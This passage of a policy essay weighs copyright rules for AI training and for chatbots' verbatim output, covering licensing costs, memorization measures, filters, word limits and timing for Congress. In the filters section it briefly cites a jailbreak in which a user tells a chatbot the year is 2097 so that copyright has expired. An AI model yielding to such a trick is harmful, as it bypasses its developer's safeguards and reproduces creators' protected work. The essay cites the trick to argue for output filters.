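The harm from free training also takes time to appear. Articles that already exist cost nothing more to write, so free training on them adds $20 each and discourages nobody. A developer that relies mostly on old material will therefore see only the benefits at first, and the harm later, when it needs new articles that people have stopped writing. A farsighted developer could pay the 200 writers to continue, but its rivals could then train on their articles for nothing, so no single company has much reason to pay unless the others must pay too.

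### Could developers afford to pay?

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024, that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. Even if that is true, it does not show that developers cannot pay for the material. The claim may also be overstated. In June 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and its collaborators released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that was openly licensed or out of copyright. Two models they trained on it performed about as well as the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. But those models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a similar test at the scale of the leading models.

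The cost depends mostly on how many works a developer has to license. At the $5,000 per title that HarperCollins arranged for some of its books, licensing half a million books for three years would cost $2.5 billion, or about $830 million a year. Licensing all seven million files that Anthropic downloaded from pirate sites would cost $35 billion. But $5,000 is probably too high for an average book, and a developer would not license books that added little to its model. A cost of $830 million a year is under 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually. The *Bartz* settlement did not keep Anthropic from going public.

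A start-up with revenue of $10 million could not pay any of these sums. EFF's warning that licensing would entrench the largest companies is convincing if every developer has to pay a similar fixed price or negotiate thousands of deals. It is much weaker against a fee based on revenue, which at 2% would cost that start-up $200,000. Free training would not make the market equal, because small developers would still lack the computing power of large ones. But EFF's warning does count against a ruling that simply requires developers to get permission, because it would apply to companies of every size.

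The argument about China is harder to assess. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use. The Justice Department has since told Judge Stein much the same. Chinese law does place some limits on developers. Rules from 2023 require them to respect intellectual property when they train models, and in 2024 a Guangzhou court held an AI service liable for producing pictures of the character Ultraman. But it is uncertain how strictly China will enforce such rules, and its government could relax them if it thought they were holding its companies back.

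The design of a payment rule again matters more than whether there is one. American copyright law generally covers only copying in the United States, so a fee for training there would fall on American developers and miss Chinese ones. It would also encourage American companies to train in Japan or Singapore. A levy on revenue from American customers would treat Chinese and American chatbots alike, wherever they were trained, although it would miss free models that people download. If cheap training data is vital to national security, the whole country benefits from it, so it is unclear why novelists and newspapers should bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

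### Will people stop making new work?

Rights holders argue that unpaid training will eventually leave AI companies with nothing new to train on. The evidence so far is mixed. Established e-book authors have published more, while illustrators on some sites have posted less. The effect probably depends on why people create and what it costs them. Academics write papers for their careers, and many people post online for fun, so neither group needs a licence fee. An investigative reporter needs a salary for months before having anything to publish, and a chatbot can summarise the findings within minutes. The argument is therefore most plausible for news, though cheaper competition and lost search traffic would threaten newspapers even if developers paid for training.

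Creators may withhold their work from developers long before they stop creating. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training datasets, examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that robots.txt restrictions added over about a year had put roughly 5% of C4's text off limits to crawlers that obey them, including at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions also affect search engines, archives and academic researchers whose crawlers the websites may not have meant to exclude. A licensing system might keep more of the web open by giving publishers a reason to let crawlers in.

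### What governments could not estimate

Parliament required the UK government to assess these effects. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment*, from March 2026, puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and does not choose between the options. The government said this was because the evidence and the international situation were changing too quickly. It promised a full assessment alongside any future legislation.

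A year earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025) gave no estimate. It came out of several months of discussion among invited economists and sets out questions for other researchers, such as how training affects creators' incentives and how developers get access to data. The Office takes no position on the ideas in it. The contributors include Gans, Greenstein, Nagaraj, Reimers and Waldfogel. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from a small group of people who were also telling the government that it needed more evidence.

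Some of the missing evidence is in companies' files. Developers could train otherwise identical models with and without licensed news or recent novels and measure the difference, which would help answer Chhabria's question about market dilution. A court can get existing test results only from the companies in the case, so the Federal Trade Commission is better placed to collect them. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, it can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing, as it did in 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It could ask every large developer what it pays for data and publish the totals without revealing individual contracts.

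The Census Bureau already uses tax records to publish one measure of creators' incomes, the receipts of self-employed artists, writers and performers. Those figures arrive a couple of years late and do not separate novelists from dancers, but the Bureau could produce more detailed ones if Congress paid for them. Congress could also phase in a new payment rule, for example by covering news first and books two years later, so that economists could study its effects by comparing the two.

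## Who could write a workable rule on verbatim copying, and when?

Few people defend a chatbot that reproduces whole newspaper articles, and Giella reports that even the White House, which considers training lawful, wants to protect creators from infringing outputs. The main disagreement is over which verbatim copying to prohibit, so the issue is a good practical test of courts, legislatures and agencies.

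### How much copying the law allows now

An author who sues over an AI answer must show that it is substantially similar to the protected parts of her work. Courts set aside facts, stock phrases and other unprotected material, then compare what is left, but their tests differ. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, combines an objective analysis with an ordinary observer's response. The Second Circuit asks whether the defendant took enough of what pleases a lay audience. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) calls such tests vague and suggests that a precise definition may be impossible.

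Newspapers depend on the rule about verbatim copying more than novelists do. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that news articles conveying mainly facts get "thin" protection, which covers only verbatim or nearly identical copying. A novel gets "thick" protection, so even a heavily reworded version may infringe.

Lawyers call copying de minimis when it is too trivial to count. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) distinguish taking very little of a work from taking a whole work that hardly anyone would notice, such as a picture briefly visible behind an actor. They suggest that the second kind of de minimis copying could include text that a model has memorized but users cannot practically get out. No court has ruled on that idea, and they cite a study that found de minimis arguments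 usually fail.

Appeals courts disagree about whether the de minimis exception applies to music samples. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit rejected it for sound recordings, as *Tiny Takes, Big Consequences* (2025) explains. The court told musicians, "Get a license or do not sample." Eleven years later, the Ninth Circuit allowed the exception in a case about Madonna's song "Vogue", whose producer had copied 0.23 seconds of horns, according to Judge Graber's opinion in *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. The Ninth Circuit asks whether an average audience would recognise the copying. *The De Minimis Exception in Digital Music Sampling* (2017) points out that this test causes complications that the Sixth Circuit's simpler rule avoids. The Sixth Circuit relied on a provision about sound recordings, so its rule would not apply to text.

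No fixed number of words is always safe to copy from a text. The Authors Guild gives the example of *The Nation*, which lost in the Supreme Court because the roughly 300 words it printed from Gerald Ford's memoir came from the central passage on his pardon of Richard Nixon. Some publishers tell their authors that quoting 250 words is always acceptable. The University of Minnesota Libraries warn that such rules reflect a publisher's caution about legal risk and can be too strict or, for a very short work, too lenient.

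### Two requests for one article

Suppose a newspaper puts a 1,000-word article behind a paywall and lets anyone read the first 150 words. A user pastes those 150 words into a chatbot and asks it to continue, and the chatbot returns the next 200 words of the article word for word. Another user types only the headline and gets the whole article.

Without a licence, returning the whole article would almost certainly infringe under current law. Returning 200 words probably would too, because a fifth of the article is not trivial, but the developer has a better argument in that case. Haviv and colleagues think the user's role matters, including how specific the prompt was and how much of the text the user supplied. The newspaper could reply that the 150 words were free to everyone, and that the chatbot supplied the part readers normally pay for.

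The table applies four possible rules to both requests.

| Rule | Next 200 words | Whole article | What developers would probably do | Who could make the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reproduction infringes | Infringes | Infringes | Block every close match, including fair quotations | Congress |
| Reproduction infringes only if it replaces the original in ordinary use | Depends on how many people do this | Infringes if users can get it routinely | Make copying inconvenient, and perhaps keep fewer logs | Courts |
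| Safe harbour for developers who filter outputs and respond to notices | No damages if the filter met the standard | Developer may lose protection, because the filter missed an obvious request | Build the required filter and do no more | Congress, with an agency setting the standard |
| No more than 50 consecutive words | Infringes | Infringes | Keep matches just under the limit | An agency, if Congress authorises it |

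### Banning every match, or only substitutes

A simple ban on any reproduction would cover a great deal of harmless text. Chatbots' ordinary answers contain many short strings that also appear on the web, so a workable ban would need a minimum length, which would make it a word limit. An outright ban would also stop chatbots from helping with a book review that quotes two sentences. Judges could not adopt such a ban, because under section 107 fair use is not infringement. Congress would have to amend that section, and the new law might face a First Amendment challenge.

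Damages for the outputs alone might be affordable. OpenAI's measured rate for news articles implies about 1,200 copied passages in a billion conversations. If each came from a different registered work, the minimum award of $750 per work would total $900,000. The real total would be higher, since that rate covers only a few publishers, but most owners would never find out that a chatbot had repeated their work.

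The ban would be much more burdensome if it applied to text memorized in a model's weights, because each download of the model could then infringe. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason to treat downloadable models more harshly than hosted ones, and would prefer a rule based on whether a model generates infringing output. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

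The substitution rule is narrower still, because it covers only copies that replace the original. The newspaper probably doesn't lose a subscription when a single user gets 200 words. But that user can paste the new text back in and ask for more, and four more requests would complete the article. If thousands of people did this, or someone sold a tool that did it for them, the same 200 words would be part of a substitute for the newspaper.

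Courts are well suited to writing this rule because it is close to the fourth fair use factor, and discovery lets them examine how people use a product. They drew a similar distinction in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), which Lee (2025) lists in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In that case, a clipping service lost because its excerpts substituted for the news articles. Lee also testified that the developer of a model that routinely produces infringing passages might lose its fair use defence even for training. That would give developers a strong reason to prevent copying, although "routinely" is vague.

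If publishers must prove how people use the product, a developer could protect itself under the substitution rule by keeping fewer logs. A court could respond by presuming substitution when a developer has destroyed the evidence. This presumption would not help with models that people run on their own computers.

### Filters and notices

The 1998 law's safe harbour for websites probably does not protect chatbots. One part covers material stored at a user's direction, and *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) doubts that text written by a model qualifies. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) concludes that the law's safe harbours do not apply to most stages of making and running generative AI. Developers would therefore need a new statute for similar protection.

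Copying the old notice-and-takedown procedure would not work well. A notice to a website identifies the copied work and its location so that the website can remove the file, but a chatbot's answer has no location until somebody asks for it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that a notice to an AI company concerns future outputs, which may resemble the work in different ways. The newspaper might also never learn that the user had received its article. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) argues that notice and takedown depends on infringement happening in public, whereas most chatbot conversations are private.

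A better safe harbour would let owners submit their works in advance and require developers to block answers that reproduce long passages from them. Developers can already do part of this. OpenAI (2026) says that checking every answer against all its training text is infeasible, so its filter checks only sequences that internal tests found the models were more likely to repeat. The filter might miss an article that OpenAI had not tested or that appeared after its tests. Under a statute, an independent laboratory could test the filter by asking for a work directly or by pasting in its opening lines, and owners could add works missing from the filter.

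The statute should not accept a written instruction to the model as a filter. *Generative AI’s end-run around copyright won’t be resolved by the courts* gives the example of a user who defeats such an instruction by telling the chatbot that the year is 2097 and the copyright has expired. This trick would not work on an output filter.

Courts can reward filters after the fact, as Judge Alsup partly did in *Bartz*, but they cannot promise immunity to every developer who installs one. Congress can, though copyright owners would lose some compensation as a result. In the paywall example, the newspaper would get nothing for the first 200 words if the filter had met the standard. A freelance writer who had never heard of the system would also be less likely than a large newspaper to submit her work.

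### Choosing a number

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that a limit of 50 consecutive words would not be hard for a developer to meet. In the New York authors' case, OpenAI's expert found 14 passages from the authors' books in 20 million conversations. Twelve had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. A 50-word limit would have forbidden only those two, and a 150-word limit would have forbidden none. This evidence is provisional because of the news publishers' dispute over the sample. The 50-word limit would still forbid both answers in the paywall example.

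A percentage limit could give very different results from a 50-word limit. The longest match the authors' expert could extract was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. That is nearly 38 times the 50-word limit but only 0.62% of the novel, so a 1% limit would allow it. But the 50-word limit would let a chatbot print all of a poem shorter than that. The 1976 classroom guidelines partly avoided this by limiting prose excerpts to the lower of a word count and a percentage.

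The agency would also have to decide what counts as a match. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) measures copying in six ways, including the longest unbroken match and the combined length of all matches of at least six words. Suppose a chatbot repeats 200 words of an article but changes every twentieth word. The longest match is 19 words, but the matches add up to 190. A limit on consecutive words could therefore allow an answer that a limit on the total would forbid.

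Counting very short matches causes the opposite error. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that counted matches as short as five words. In 24 of the study's 243 results, the researchers reported that a model had memorized 20% to 51% of a book, although no single output contained a matching run of more than 20 words from the same excerpt.

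Even a good measure of copying needs a limit that covers the whole conversation, or a user could collect an article 49 words at a time. A cap on the rate of copying across all conversations is a poor alternative, because a developer could meet it without copying less. If it attracted enough people who wanted help with spreadsheets to double its total conversations, its rate would halve even though it reproduced just as many articles.

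Courts would struggle to explain why the limit should be 50 words and not 40. Congress could choose a number by compromise but might leave it unchanged for decades, as it did with the piano-roll royalty. An agency could test several limits and revise the number when products change. It could also treat the limit as a presumption, so that shorter matches would normally be safe but a developer could still argue that a longer quotation was fair.

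### Kaplow on rules and standards

The law professor Louis Kaplow analysed this kind of choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), where lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act and a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right limit in advance. Standards usually take more work to apply, because drivers, lawyers and judges have to determine it in each case. Kaplow concluded that rules become more attractive the more often the same kind of conduct occurs.

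Suppose an agency spends $30 million designing a word limit, after which each dispute costs $200,000. The substitution standard costs nothing to design, but each dispute under it costs $3.2 million. The limit is cheaper after ten disputes. Over 100 disputes, the limit costs $50 million and the standard costs $320 million. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of wrong decisions, which could be high if the agency chose a bad limit.

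AI adds a practical reason to prefer a rule to a standard. A chatbot may give a billion answers in a month, and its filter cannot apply the four fair use factors to each one. Somebody has to turn the standard into a setting, such as a maximum length for verbatim matches, before the product runs. Under current law, the developer's engineers choose that setting, and a court may review it years later. A numerical rule would move the choice to a public body.

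Precedent can make a standard more predictable, because later developers can see how courts have applied it. After *Google Books*, a company building a similar search engine knew that short, scattered snippets were probably safe. But that decision concerned one product with several safeguards, so a chatbot developer cannot use it to determine how many words a chatbot may return.

### Waiting for the appeals

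When Lee advised Congress to wait in July 2025, more than forty AI copyright suits were pending, and two judges had ruled on training language models. He wanted other trial courts, the appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court to consider the question first. He was particularly worried about categorical rules. For example, if developers could claim fair use only for lawfully made copies, the richest companies could buy and scan millions of books, but small companies and independent researchers could not afford to. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, thought Congress had to act, as McDermott reported in *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* (2025).

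The courts have not moved quickly since then. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending suits over generative AI. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross concerned a search engine. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) reported on 5 November that American courts still had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work. The *Ross* ruling came 16 months after the trial judge permitted the appeal, and the *Google Books* appeal took almost two years. If Judge Stein rules in early 2027, an appeals court might decide between mid-2028 and early 2029, and the Supreme Court could take another year. The authors' case covers OpenAI's models only up to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the company has released newer ones since.

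Congress has less reason to wait for the courts on verbatim copying than on training. The appeals may not address outputs at all, and the New York publishers are holding back their output claims against OpenAI. If Congress waits until 2029, it could learn a lot about training but very little about how many words a chatbot may repeat.

People who want Congress to act sooner often cite uncertainty. In *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, Levine (2025) argues that the lawsuits could bankrupt AI companies or drive them to Japan or Singapore. He wants Congress to declare training fair use and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, design an opt-out. American Action Forum's *The Future of AI Copyright Litigation* says Congress will have to reconcile the judges' different views on piracy and market harm. Investment in AI companies during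 the litigation makes Levine's fears look exaggerated. His proposal would also leave the limit on verbatim output undecided.

The argument from irreversible harm is stronger. If a local newspaper closes, a ruling in its favour three years later will not bring back its reporters. Lemley and Cooper write that removing a text completely from a trained model is very difficult and perhaps impossible, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A judge will also be more reluctant to order a product's withdrawal once hospitals and schools rely on it. These concerns apply more to training than to verbatim output, since a developer can add a filter to a hosted chatbot without retraining the model.

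But statutes can become entrenched too. In *Zombie Copyright*, an essay on the fiftieth anniversary of the 1976 Copyright Act, Lessig (2026) describes how Congress replaced a system in which authors had to claim copyright with one in which protection is automatic. That seemed sensible when the law mainly affected commercial publishers. Twenty years later, digital technology brought ordinary people's creative work under the same law, a change no member of Congress had anticipated. Lemley and Cooper would ideally change the Act's definition of a copy, but they fear that this Congress and its lobbyists would make matters worse.

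### Statutes that expire

An expiry date reduces the cost of a mistake. Suppose that having no rule, or the wrong one, costs $100 million a year. If Congress acts now, it has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong rule. If it waits three years for the courts, it will choose the right one.

- Waiting costs $300 million.
- Acting now costs an expected $800 million if a wrong rule lasts 20 years.
- Acting now costs an expected $160 million if the statute expires after four years and Congress then corrects it.

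The figures are invented, but they show why Lee's advice is more persuasive against a permanent statute than against a temporary one. An expiry date does not guarantee that Congress will correct a bad rule, though. Congress gave satellite television companies a temporary compulsory licence in 1988, renewed it repeatedly, and made a narrower version permanent in 2019. Each renewal gave lobbyists another chance to bargain. Developers might also hesitate to build an expensive filter for a rule that could expire in four years, so the statute should continue to protect them after it expires for outputs produced while it was in force.

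### Dividing the work

Congress could let judges decide whether a type of output infringes, and fix the payment for each passage by statute. The parties would then not have to argue about what 200 words of a news article are worth. But a low fee would give developers little reason to prevent copying. At $5 a passage, 1,200 passages would cost a developer $6,000, which is probably much less than the cost of maintaining a good filter. The fee therefore has to reflect both the newspaper's loss and the chance that nobody notices the copying.

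The Copyright Office's small claims tribunal could handle individual claims more cheaply than a federal court, but defendants can currently refuse to take part. Congress could make participation a condition of the safe harbour.

An agency could set the word limit and approve filters. It would have to publish a proposal and invite comments. McSherry and Noble (2026) say in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that the New York litigation affects billions of people outside the case. Any of them could comment on a proposed limit without hiring a lawyer, although organised groups would probably send the most detailed evidence.

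The Copyright Office has relevant experience. Every three years it reviews exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress adopts new ones that expire unless renewed. But Congress gave the Office that role, and the Office's existing powers do not let it write a binding definition of fair use. Congress would have to grant that power clearly, especially since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

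Control of the Office is also in dispute. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Office and let the president appoint its head with the Senate's consent. An article on Techdirt opposed the bill, arguing that it would make the Office more political and that the Office was already not neutral in copyright debates. Under the bill, a president who had sided with developers in court could choose the person who sets their word limit. Congress could reduce this risk by having NIST run the technical tests and by requiring the Office to set the limit within a statutory range, such as 30 to 100 words.
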